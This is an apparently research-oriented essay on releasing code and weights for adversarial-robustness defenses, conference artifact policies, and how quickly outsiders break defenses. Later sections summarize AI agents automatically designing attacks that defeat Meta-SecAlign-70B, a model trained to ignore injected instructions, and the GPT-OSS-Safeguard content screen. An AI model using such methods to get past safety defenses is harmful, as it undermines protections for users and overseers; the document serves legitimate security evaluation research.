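Original weights matter most when the differences between defenses are small. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models, two of them undefended networks for comparison. They chose only models whose original code and weights were public, "for fair evaluation". One of their main findings is that the ranking of two defenses can depend on how much the attacker can change the input. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than standard adversarial training when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and less accurate at 0.15. If either model had been a retrained copy, a reader could reasonably have asked whether the ranking changed because of the methods or because of one unlucky training run.

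The same experiments indicate how much an analyst loses by having to attack through queries alone. At the usual limit of 8 steps, a gradient attack left the standard adversarially trained model with 48.3% accuracy, and the best attack that used only the model's output probabilities, with up to 20,000 queries, left it with 48.6%. The gap was much larger for random self-ensemble, a defense that adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. The gradient attack left it with 23.5%, the best query attack with 48.6% and a more common query attack with 79.7%, so query access overestimated its robustness by at least 25 points. (This defense was designed for a different kind of limit, so the figures compare the attacks and don't refute the defense.) An analyst who has only query access cannot tell whether a robustness estimate is nearly right or far too high.

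### Weights without the training code

Some authors release a model without the code that trained it. Outsiders can then attack the model and check the paper's figure, but they can't find out why the model is robust. For example, two of the models by Gowal and colleagues have the same architecture, so their weight files have the same layout. One scores 65.88% under AutoAttack and the other 57.20%. According to the software page, the first used additional training data and the second did not. Attacking the models wouldn't reveal this, so if a paper wrongly credited the difference of almost nine points to a new training method, attack-based tests wouldn't expose the error.

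A subtler problem is that a model may score well partly by luck. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between runs roughly in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that a team trains ten models and publishes the best. On average, that model will beat the team's typical run by about 0.46 points, even though the method is no better. Bartoldson and colleagues recount that one record on CIFAR-10 beat the previous one by 0.38 points, 71.07% against 70.69%, and the paper reporting it credited a change of architecture. That explanation may well be right. The 0.3 is only an assumption, and if the true standard deviation were 0.1, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But the released weights come from a single run, so attacking them more thoroughly can't show how much accuracy varies between runs. To measure that, an outsider needs the training code and enough computing time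 to run it several times with and without the new component.

Without the training code, analysts can also miss a simple mistake, such as test images included in the training data. The model may then do well on those images under any attack, and its measured robustness will not carry over to new images. Attacks on new images might reveal the problem, but the training code and a list of the training data would show its source directly.

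## How conferences ask for code and models, and how many authors comply

Authors decide whether to release their code and trained models, but a conference can make release a condition of acceptance. Researchers publish many defenses at four security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS) and three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR).

In 2019 ICML told authors that submitting code was optional and that only reviewers and chairs would see it. In 2020 NeurIPS expected code for accepted papers by the deadline for the final version, but did not require it. USENIX Security was much stricter in 2025. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper faces immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, if its authors do not share their artifacts (code, data and other material behind the results) publicly and permanently. For 2026 USENIX Security set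 an earlier deadline, requiring authors to provide artifacts with the submission.

### The rules for 2026 and 2027

The other six conferences are less strict. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires authors to show reviewers any artifacts that the main claims depend on, but only encourages authors to publish them afterwards. IEEE S&P and NDSS strongly encourage release for their 2027 conferences. NeurIPS (2026) and ICML encourage authors to submit code, and ICLR encourages a short, optional statement on reproducibility.

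| Conference | Code | Trained models | When due | Grounds for withholding | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | condition of acceptance | on the list of possible artifacts | with the paper | licences, secrecy agreements, ethical concerns, early misuse of attacks | reviewers, then an artifact committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | condition of review if main claims depend on it | on the list | up to 3 days after the paper (second cycle) | licences, disclosure of vulnerabilities, people's safety or privacy, early misuse of attacks | reviewers; artifact committee if authors apply |
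| IEEE S&P 2027 | strong encouragement | on the list | by the paper deadline; evaluation follows acceptance | no reason needed | artifact committee if authors apply |
| NDSS 2027 | strong encouragement | on the list | after acceptance | no reason needed | artifact committee if authors apply |
| NeurIPS 2026 | encouragement, plus a compulsory checklist | code of ethics mentions weights | as a supplement to the submission | explanation if submitted code cannot run by itself | reviewers |
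| ICML 2026 | encouragement; availability counts in the decision | instructions mention code and data | with the paper | no reason needed | reviewers |

USENIX Security checks artifacts twice. Each paper must have an "Open Science" appendix that lists everything needed to evaluate the contribution and how reviewers can get it. Authors who withhold an artifact must explain why. If the reviewers reject the explanation, the authors must provide the artifact or the paper will not be published. An acceptable reason for withholding one item does not cover the others, so authors with a proprietary dataset still have to publish their code.

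After conditional acceptance, authors submit the anonymous link that reviewers used and a permanent public copy. An artifact evaluation committee checks that the two match and that nothing supporting the main contributions is missing. In the second cycle of 2026, most authors had from 14 to 21 May to submit both, and the committee's decisions were due on 9 June, two days before the final papers.

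USENIX requires the permanent copy to be in an archive such as Zenodo. It does not accept GitHub, where owners can change or delete their files. A rule like this would have given outsiders one fixed version of Sabre to attack. IEEE S&P, which published Sabre, now tells authors not to update their repositories after the paper deadline, but still doesn't require them to provide one.

The rules are less clear about trained models than about code. USENIX's main policy for 2026 gives datasets, scripts, binaries and source code as examples, and models appear only in the longer list in its call for artifacts. For 2027 USENIX puts models in the main policy, as ACM CCS did for 2026. Authors could still argue that training code is enough because reviewers can use it to produce a model, but that can take weeks of computing, so few reviewers are likely to try. A more useful ACM CCS rule requires artifacts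 to correspond to the results in the submitted paper. On a strict reading, only the evaluated weights satisfy it.

NeurIPS comes close to the 2019 request by Carlini and colleagues in its code of ethics, which says that people who release artifacts should make the necessary information accessible, including weights, "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". But its supplementary file can be at most 100 MB, and a network normally stores each weight in 4 bytes:

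$$\frac{100\times 10^6\ \text{bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per weight}} = 25\ \text{million weights}$$

WideResNet-28-10, a common choice for CIFAR-10 defenses, has about 36.5 million weights, which take up 146 MB. Authors can put the weights on an anonymous host and link to them, but that is extra work for something optional. ACM CCS lets authors submit a representative part of a very large artifact. This is sensible for a dataset, but part of a network's weights is no use to anyone who wants to attack the model. If an artifact can't be cut down, the CCS chairs may be able to offer storage.

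In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including its supplementary material. Any code submitted for review therefore becomes public in the version reviewers received, without a further decision by the authors. This may discourage some authors from submitting code.

USENIX's 2027 rules are stricter in some ways. Authors have three extra days to upload artifacts, which they then may not change, and they should show reviewers even material they cannot publish, if at all possible. However, the policy now encourages release "while maintaining data confidentiality and industry protections", and acceptance requires publication only of submitted artifacts that can be made public. One exemption is also broader than in 2026, when authors could withhold artifacts to stop attackers from using adversarial methods before defenses were in place. The 2027 wording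 is only "adversarial risk", which authors could more easily cite to withhold a defense.

### What artifact evaluation checks

Most artifact evaluation takes place after a conference has accepted the paper. A committee can award up to three badges, which IEEE S&P defines as follows for 2027:

- **Available:** anyone can download the artifact from a permanent public archive.
- **Functional:** the artifact has adequate documentation, contains the key components described in the paper, and runs on machines other than the authors'.
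- **Reproduced:** the committee can use it to obtain the paper's main results, within an allowed tolerance.

NDSS's *Call for AEC Members* expects artifact evaluators to be mainly experienced graduate students and postdocs, who do five reviews a year, each taking about 10 to 15 hours. They first check whether the artifact works at all. For the summer cycle of the 2026 conference, NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* set aside a week for this "kick-the-tires" stage, in which authors answer the committee's preliminary questions. It scheduled decisions for about six weeks later.

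According to IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026, evaluators use the authors' instructions as a guide. For a defense, they would normally install the software, load the weights, run the supplied attack and compare the accuracy with the paper's.

An "available" badge is no evidence that a defense works. sysartifacts' *Badges*, which defines the badges for a 2022 USENIX systems conference, says this badge sets no further requirements on "functionality, correctness, or documentation". A "reproduced" badge means more, but it still isn't evidence of security. Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy under attack $A$ and the evaluators get 59.8%. They have confirmed only the upper bound $R_A(\theta)$, which is misleading if the attack is weak or has a bug. For example, anyone who ran Sabre's first public evaluation code unmodified would have run the line that undermined the attack.

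Scaled-down experiments, which IEEE S&P allows when the full version takes too long, can make this problem worse. An attack with fewer steps or restarts finds fewer adversarial examples, so the defense looks better than it would in the full test. Testing fewer pictures is safer, provided the choice is random, because it makes the result less precise without favouring the defense. With 100 pictures and a true figure of 50%, the standard error is

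$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. This is too imprecise to rank two good defenses, but it is enough to expose one whose accuracy is really close to zero.

None of the badge definitions calls for a new attack, but evaluators could run a standard one, such as AutoAttack, on the released weights within a 10-to-15-hour review. This would catch some of the worst errors before the paper appeared, though it would not expose weaknesses that only an adaptive attack can find.

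### How many authors release their work

The website secartifacts collects security conferences' evaluations of the artifacts authors submit, including how many earned each badge. For IEEE S&P 2026, its *Results* page lists 56 artifacts as available, 46 as functional and 37 as reproduced. In another round, 112 of 114 artifacts were available, 97 were functional and 70 were reproduced. In a third, 61 of 63 were available, 59 were functional and 45 were reproduced.

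Between 60% and 75% of these artifacts earned the "reproduced" badge. Some of the others never applied for it, because authors choose which badges to request. In the round of 63 artifacts, 45 earned the badge, which secartifacts gives as 90% of requests, so about 50 applied and about five failed. These figures cover all kinds of security research and leave out authors who submitted nothing, so they don't show what share of papers comply.

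In *"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility"*, presented at ACM CCS, Olszewski and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found that artifacts that had passed an evaluation worked more often than others, but found no statistically significant difference in availability between the years before and after the conferences introduced evaluation committees.

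The position paper *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* is more positive about availability. It says that evaluation and badges have improved the availability and quality of artifacts but have not yet led to more reuse. The count by Olszewski and colleagues seems to be better evidence on availability for the period it covers, but it ends before USENIX's requirement and so tests only voluntary evaluation. A similar count of papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether a requirement works better.

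Researchers seem to release code for their defenses more often than they used to. Carlini and Wagner in 2017 and Athalye and colleagues in 2018 could get complete code for fewer than half of the defenses they examined. A 2025 systematic review of defenses against backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model) found that about 80% of the publications it considered provide source code. However, the two early samples are tiny, and the review covers a different kind of attack. The 2018 test was also for complete code, which may be a stricter standard than providing source code.

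All three counts are of code. The secartifacts totals may include trained models but don't list them separately. Croce and Hein recorded weights, but built their list largely from models they could get. None of these figures gives the share of defense papers that release the weights behind their results, which an outside analyst would most like to know.

### Whether to require release

The main argument for requiring release is that voluntary evaluation does not seem to have made code and models more available. Authors have little reason of their own to release code, because withholding it saves them a little work and makes it less likely that someone will embarrass them, while outsiders are the ones who have to rebuild the defense.

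The time needed to check compliance depends on what the conference requires. If two evaluators each spend 10 to 15 hours on an artifact, reproducing the results of 114 papers takes 2,280 to 3,420 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At that rate, a machine-learning conference with 5,000 accepted papers would need at least 100,000 hours. Checking that files exist, match the reviewed version and are in a permanent archive takes far less time. USENIX makes only this availability check compulsory, which seems sensible for a conference of its size.

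Anonymous review adds work for authors, who have to remove names, account details and change history from their code. ACM CCS also rules out personal websites and Google Drive, where authors could track visiting reviewers or alter files. ACM CCS discourages archives such as Zenodo during review because they usually reveal who uploaded the material, while USENIX requires such an archive after acceptance. Authors may therefore have to prepare two copies, one for review and one for the archive. The three extra days that ACM CCS and USENIX now allow should help, and the added work does not justify withholding the files after review.

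Industrial authors may not own the data or may lack permission to publish the model. One compromise is to let the committee inspect the material in confidence. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* for 2025 accepts artifacts that are not public, and USENIX lets authors with proprietary files apply for the "functional" and "reproduced" badges. IEEE S&P refuses to evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. This policy is better for independent security analysis, because a confidential check confirms the authors' numbers but leaves everyone else unable to attack the defense. But a company that cannot publish its model may submit no artifact under this policy, and then the committee cannot check even the reported numbers.

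A requirement can also lead authors to release code only to satisfy it. ACM CCS threatens to reject papers with "empty or dubious artifacts" without review, so its chairs evidently expect some. In the USENIX Security 2026 results on secartifacts, several papers have only the "available" badge. The other badges are optional, so their absence doesn't mean the code is bad, but the committee hasn't confirmed that it runs. Poor code may still help an analyst, who can look up a setting that the paper leaves out, but a missing weights file is harder to work around.

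A release requirement at one conference has limited effect because papers can go to another. USENIX rejects machine-learning papers that it considers irrelevant to systems security, and NDSS may do the same when a paper's main contribution is to machine learning. A defense that is mainly a new training method is therefore more likely to go to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where release is voluntary. Authors who prefer to keep their model private can also choose one of those conferences.

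## Whether release speeds up independent attacks

People who ask for release usually expect two effects. Outsiders should finish a first sound evaluation sooner, and it should become more likely that anyone does one at all. A single inequality covers both. Let $T(1)$ be the time from publication to the first sound outside evaluation if the authors release their code and trained model, and $T(0)$ the time if they withhold them, with $T=\infty$ if nobody ever evaluates the defense. The claim is that, for any period $t$ from a few weeks to many years,

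$$P\big(T(1)\le t\big) > P\big(T(0)\le t\big).$$

Each defense is either released or not, so no one can observe how long the same defense takes to receive an independent evaluation both with and without release. Evaluations that confirm a defense also count, but researchers mostly publish breaks, so nearly all the available dates are for breaks.

The time to an independent attack can be split into three parts, $T=W+B+E$, where $W$ is the wait until a capable outsider starts work, $B$ is the time needed to get a working copy of the defense, and $E$ is the time spent evaluating it. Release shortens $B$, and may also shorten $W$ if people prefer to attack defenses they can download.

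### Cases with dates

| Defense | Published | What the attackers had | Outside break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | incomplete code, so they rebuilt it | 2018 | 0% accuracy without adversarial training |
| Adversarial logit pairing (similar outputs for a picture and its altered copy) | March 2018 | public code and weights | July 2018 | 0.6% accuracy |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ) | 2019 | code and weights from the authors | February 2020 | accuracy from 48% to 0% |
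| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture) | 2019 | code from the authors, weights for two versions | February 2020 | accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | 2020 | public weights | February 2020 | accuracy from 30% to 11% |
| Trapdoors (planted weaknesses that attract attacks) | November 2020 | code and weights from the authors | September 2020 | detector worse than guessing |
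| Sabre | May 2024 | public code, in changing versions | by March 2024 | 0% accuracy |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B (language model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input) | 2025 | public weights | by March 2026 | 50 of 50 attacks succeeded |

Publication is a poor starting point for measuring how long it takes to break a defense. Attacks broke the trapdoor defense and Sabre before their conferences took place, so the delays for both defenses are negative. The date for Meta-SecAlign comes from one published attack, and somebody may have broken it earlier.

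The dates also depend on how researchers publish attacks. Reviewers seldom consider breaking a single defense a contribution, so attackers break eight, ten or thirteen defenses and publish the results together. Three rows in the table have the same date because one team broke all three defenses for one paper. A defense from early 2019 and one from 2020 can therefore have very different delays for reasons unrelated to code access.

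### A break in two and a half hours

Working time is easier to measure than calendar time, and for one attack there is a complete recording. Nicholas Carlini received the code for the trapdoor defense, including a trained model, from its developers about two months before their paper appeared at ACM CCS 2020. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) starts before he first opened the code and runs until he had finished.

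He spent the first 26 minutes of the 148-minute session on setup and on explaining the defense. At 44 minutes, his ordinary gradient attack matched the paper's results. By 72 minutes he had broken the defense, and he checked the attack on a clean copy of the authors' code. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random natural image, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. The first successful attack lowered the AUC to 0.40, and the final attack, at 142 minutes, lowered it to 0.017.

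If rebuilding would again have taken five times as long as the evaluation, $E$ is about 2.5 hours and $B$ about 12 hours. Saving those 12 hours matters to the person doing the work, but it hardly shortens a delay of months. In a case like this, release can bring the calendar date forward noticeably only by shortening $W$. It seems plausible that an expert might spend a free afternoon on a defense that works as soon as it is downloaded, but never get round to one that would first take two days to rebuild, though the recording can't confirm this.

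Carlini concluded instead that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defense. He used standard techniques and describes much of the work as mechanical. He was also one of the most experienced attackers in the field, so his time of 148 minutes is probably close to the minimum.

### Thirteen defenses in two months

The three breaks dated February 2020 come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), which contains the largest set of hand-made attacks in this literature. They attacked thirteen defenses and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of all of them. They chose defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted and that clearly illustrated some idea. When they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they included only one. They report on every defense they initially selected, so they did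 not drop any that held up.

Tramèr and colleagues did not list available code among their selection criteria, but the code for all thirteen defenses was either public or available on request, a much higher share than in the 2018 study. They mention using the defense authors' own trained models for at least four of the defenses. Before submitting their paper, they wrote to all thirteen teams and offered to share attack code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

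The attacks took two months, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). Even if all four team members worked on nothing else, each defense took less than three weeks of one person's time on average.

The code often clarified details that the papers left unclear. The paper on mixup inference, a defense that blends each input with other pictures, describes its adaptive attack one way in the main text and another in the appendix. The code showed that the evaluation used the weaker version, which averages the results of several failed attacks. Another paper's detector counts how many steps an attack needs to change the label. The paper doesn't define this attack exactly, and the code showed that the attack omits a standard operation, which weakened both the detector and its evaluation.

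Tramèr and colleagues had the code for a speech-recognition defense's detector, but not for the attack used in the defense's original evaluation. They suspected a bug in that attack, because it sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the changes to the input. Without the attack code they could not confirm this, but they broke the defense anyway.

ME-Net comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its versions differ in how they reconstruct the picture and in whether the network also gets adversarial training. The authors supplied trained models for two versions, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked both. For a third, they had no weights but had enough computing power to train a model themselves, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 13%. A fourth combined the third version's slow reconstruction method with adversarial training. Training it would have taken around 10 years of processor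 time, or more than a month on 100 processors. They could not get the authors' model, so they didn't evaluate this version.

The same team had the same code and a working attack in all four cases, and stopped only in the one where the weights were both missing and very expensive to replace. This is good evidence that a missing model can prevent an evaluation, but it is a single case, and the team had already learned most of what it wanted to know about ME-Net.

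### What the cases leave open

The dated cases cannot show that release is necessary, because the teams of 2017 and 2018 also broke defenses that they had to rebuild. Access is not sufficient either. Teams that build defenses always have all the code and weights, yet by Carlini's count, ten of thirteen such teams had tried an adaptive attack on their own defense, and all ten had missed weaknesses that four outsiders found in two months. Carlini thinks incentives are partly to blame, because someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it and making the result unpublishable. He suggests that authors have limited time and little reason to spend it on stronger attacks, not that they deliberately avoid finding weaknesses.

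A simple comparison of released and unreleased defenses would also mislead, because well-known defenses probably attract both more releases and more attackers. Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 20 well-known defenses and 80 obscure ones, and that authors release 16 of the well-known ones and 24 of the obscure ones. Outsiders attack half of the well-known defenses and 5% of the obscure ones, without caring whether the code is available. The shares attacked among released and unreleased defenses are then

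$$\frac{0.5\times 16+0.05\times 24}{40}=23\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5\times 4+0.05\times 56}{60}=8\%.$$

Release appears to almost triple the chance of an attack, although in this example it has no effect at all.

Sometimes the attacker's interest comes before the release. ME-Net and the trapdoor defense gave their code directly to people who meant to attack it. Counting these defenses as "released" would mistake a result of outside interest for its cause.

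The table also leaves out every defense that nobody attacked. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received 50 to 100 submissions proposing defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) could cite just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The two numbers are not directly comparable because many submissions are never published, but outside experts have evidently never published attacks on most defenses.

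When Carlini published his attack on Sabre in 2024, he complained that too few people were attacking defenses. He thought hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break such a defense, and he was astonished that dozens were not racing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next adversarial-example defense at one of the four main security conferences before his own attack appeared. The offer excluded machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such papers. Sabre's code was public, so missing code doesn't explain why others didn't attack it. If $W$ is long because few people want to do the work, release will do little to shorten it.

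No one has randomly assigned defenses to be released or kept secret, but USENIX Security's rule on release, from 2025, makes a weaker test possible. A researcher could measure how long outsiders took to evaluate defenses published there before and after the rule, and compare the change with the change at IEEE S&P, which only encourages release. However, each conference publishes few defenses a year, and authors can choose where to submit, so a real effect could be hard to detect.

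### Attacks by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents could speed up independent attacks because they don't need a career incentive or spare time. AutoAdvExBench measures how well they can break defenses against adversarial examples. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses, some from the researchers' own repositories and some written by other people, and 24 simplified implementations from a course on attacking defenses.

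For each defense, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image. It has to return altered versions of all 1,000 images that stay within that limit. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A computer can check this, so no expert has to spend time on failed attempts.

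In the March 2025 version, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching implementations but only 13% of the real defenses. (The paper's counts for the real defenses vary between 6 and 9 out of 51.) The best agent on real code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the teaching implementations and 21% of the real defenses. Much of the difference comes from the state of the code, because the teaching versions implement real defenses in easy-to-read code.

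The benchmark breaks an attack into four stages, which show where the best agent failed:

| Stage | Real defenses that passed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense as a function from picture to class probabilities | 31 |
| Get gradients through the whole defense | 22 |
| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated gradient attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack began. The one-line script that the 2019 guidance recommended would have helped with this step. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it lacks. Released code therefore becomes less useful with age unless someone maintains it.

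Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defense, not counting the computer. That comes to $26 for the 51 real defenses, or roughly $3 to $4 for each one broken. OpenAI's o1 was the most expensive model, at $3.74 per defense. At these prices, someone could try an agent on every new defense, though a failed attempt would give almost no evidence about whether the defense is robust. The benchmark's team warns that a success is not a definitive break, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

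The team found that giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not help, and sometimes made it do worse. They attribute this to agents getting stuck before the paper's description could help. Even giving an agent a published attack on the same defense did not significantly improve its results. Code was thus the input that mattered, but every defense in the benchmark comes with code, so the scores don't measure how much worse agents would do without it.

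These results are now out of date. By July 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and that several agents combined broke 37%. On the teaching implementations, Opus 4 broke 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, so most of the improvement was on the untidy code of the real defenses. The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones could probably break far more than 37%.

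The best evidence from 2026 concerns language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that design new attack methods instead of attacking one input at a time. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 started with more than 30 published methods, wrote variations, tested them within a fixed computing budget and repeated the process without human help. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, its best method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the agent's methods succeeded on up to 80% of 40 test queries, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

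Both models have public weights, and the attacks used those weights to compute gradients. The agent developed the method it used against Meta-SecAlign on three unrelated models, but applying it still required Meta-SecAlign's weights, so an outsider who could only query that model could not have run this attack.

*Claudini* also includes a rare test of how much released code helps, although the code is for attacks. When Opus 4.6 had the full library of earlier methods, its best attack reached a loss of 0.12, where a lower loss means the attack is closer to forcing the target output. When it started with only one method, its best loss was 2.12, even though it could search the internet. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning published methods. If attackers publish their code, as Tramèr and colleagues did, later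 attacks on other defenses should take less work too.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. The claim still holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, which remains RobustBench's standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The claim is much less convincing for an agent that can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. *Claudini* now argues that attacks designed by agents should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

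Automated attacks don't always add much. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for language-model agents, reports that an automated attacker was only slightly more successful than the original attacks. The paper leaves that setting out of its stress tests on the grounds that it put too little pressure on the defense. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such defenses, describes attack research in this area as lagging significantly behind the development of defenses.

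If agents make capable attackers plentiful, $W$ will shrink, and a missing file will account for more of the remaining delay. But agents may also get better at working without the file. Anthropic says its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer exploits for ordinary software whose source code is secret. Source code still seems to help it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had source code. If both percentages have the same baseline, then for every 100 vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 missed, Mythos Preview missed 58 without source code and 45 with it, a reduction of about 22%. Ordinary software has no equivalent of trained weights, though, and an agent cannot work out a network's weights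 by reading the paper.

Agents also make the missing experiment affordable. A researcher could randomly give the same agent only the paper for some defenses and the paper with code and weights for others. Testing the 51 real defenses in AutoAdvExBench ten times under each condition would take 1,020 runs and cost between about $500 and $3,800 at the 2025 prices. Current models may cost more, and an agent without the code would use extra computing time to rebuild each defense. The experiment would measure how much release shortens $B$ and $E$ for agents, but not whether it makes anyone more likely to attempt an attack.

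## Which defenses get evaluated

The 51 real defenses in AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark for attacks by AI agents, were selected from a much larger collection of papers. Carlini and colleagues recorded how many papers remained at each stage of the selection, and the counts give a rough idea of how few published defenses an outsider can readily examine.

### From 612,495 papers to 46

The team crawled almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years on arXiv, a public research archive. They used a simple statistical classifier to find papers that seemed to be about adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify possible defenses among them. They then dropped papers that didn't link to a code repository, chose a varied set of defenses by hand, and tried to run each one.

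| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defense | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defense, with code, and different from the others chosen | 211 |
| Code ran | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have code from more than one team. The last step of the selection gives

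$$\frac{46}{211}\approx 22\%,$$

so almost four in five of the chosen defenses dropped out even though their code was public.

The 22% figure depends on the team's time limit of a few hours per defense. Carlini and colleagues stress that a failure to run does not mean the paper contains an error. Code seems to do much better when it is new and its authors are available to help. In one of the artifact evaluation rounds described earlier, 85% of the artifacts earned the "functional" badge, though they were not a comparable sample. An outsider who finds a defense years after publication usually faces the same conditions as Carlini's team.

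Dividing 211 by 1,652 gives 13%, which understates the share of defense papers that release code. The team accepted many false positives among the 1,652 to avoid missing real defenses, and later removed near-duplicates that had code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the 1,652 papers were not about defenses and that the team discarded one near-duplicate with code for each paper it kept. Then 422 of 991 defense papers had code, or 43%. The check for links would also have missed code that authors put online without mentioning it in the paper.

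The near-duplicates were often variants of adversarial training. Dozens of these exist, and their differences matter for training but hardly affect an attacker, so the team kept only one or a few. That is sensible for a benchmark of attacks, but it makes the 211 a poor sample of what researchers publish.

### Why the code did not run

Most of the failures had one of three causes: outdated software libraries, missing instructions for installing dependencies, and missing instructions for training the model.

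Research code usually relies heavily on other people's libraries, and those libraries change. Carlini and colleagues mention code that needed TensorFlow 0.11, an early release. An outsider can try to install the old version, which may need an old version of the programming language and may not work with a current graphics processor, or can rewrite the code for the new version and risk changing the defense. If the authors didn't list the versions they used, the outsider has to guess them first.

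Missing training instructions are a problem mainly when the authors haven't released the trained model.

The counts don't separate code that stopped working from code that never worked on anyone else's computer. Some of the 165 failures may therefore be due to carelessness at release, which a check by another person would have caught, rather than age.

### RobustBench's entry conditions

Carlini's team selected defenses whose code ran, while Croce and colleagues select those whose robustness a standard attack is likely to measure accurately. They set three conditions for entry to RobustBench because they wanted AutoAttack to be accurate for nearly every model in it.

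To be evaluated, a model must have gradients with respect to its input that are generally nonzero. Thermometer encoding fails this condition because it turns pixel values into coarse steps. Testing such defenses requires other attacks, but those that use only queries tend to be weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardize because it must be adapted to each defense. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defense that relied only on zero gradients and was competitive with the best models.

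A model must also be deterministic, giving the same output whenever it gets the same picture. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs, the usual remedy, doesn't always fix this. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. If a model labels an altered picture correctly on seven runs out of ten, the usual formula doesn't specify whether that picture counts as correct.

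Finally, a model must not run an optimization loop while it classifies a picture. Defense-GAN runs one to search for a generated picture close to the input. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every round of the search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so analysts usually have to design a special attack by hand.

Of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye's team examined, these conditions would probably have excluded the seven with obfuscated gradients and admitted only the two forms of adversarial training. Detectors don't fit the benchmark either, because it only evaluates classifiers that assign every picture to a class.

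Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard. They consider reliable figures more important than including every kind of defense, and they plan to relax the conditions if someone develops a dependable standard test for the excluded kinds. According to the notes for RobustBench's website, excluded defenses with provable guarantees do improve robustness. One such defense adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the model's answers. For some pictures, this gives a mathematical guarantee, with very high probability, that no small change will alter the result.

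This seems a reasonable choice for a ranking, since a wrong figure at the top would mislead everyone who used it. But the benchmark provides no standard outside test for new filters, detectors or randomized defenses, and defenses of these kinds have often failed under adaptive attack.

### The leaderboard and the model zoo

Authors apply by filling in a form on the project's public code page. They can run the benchmark's script to produce the figures they claim, which the organisers then check. If they send their weights privately, the model appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo, the benchmark's collection of downloadable models.

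The zoo solves much of the problem that stopped Carlini's team. Croce and colleagues note that even when authors publish weights, small differences in architecture and input scaling make it slow to get many models working in one framework. The zoo's maintainers do this work once, so outsiders can load any model with two lines of code. Automatic tests check that the models still have their recorded accuracy on unaltered pictures. The zoo still needs upkeep, and Croce and colleagues warn on its software page that automatic downloads may fail with an older version of the package.

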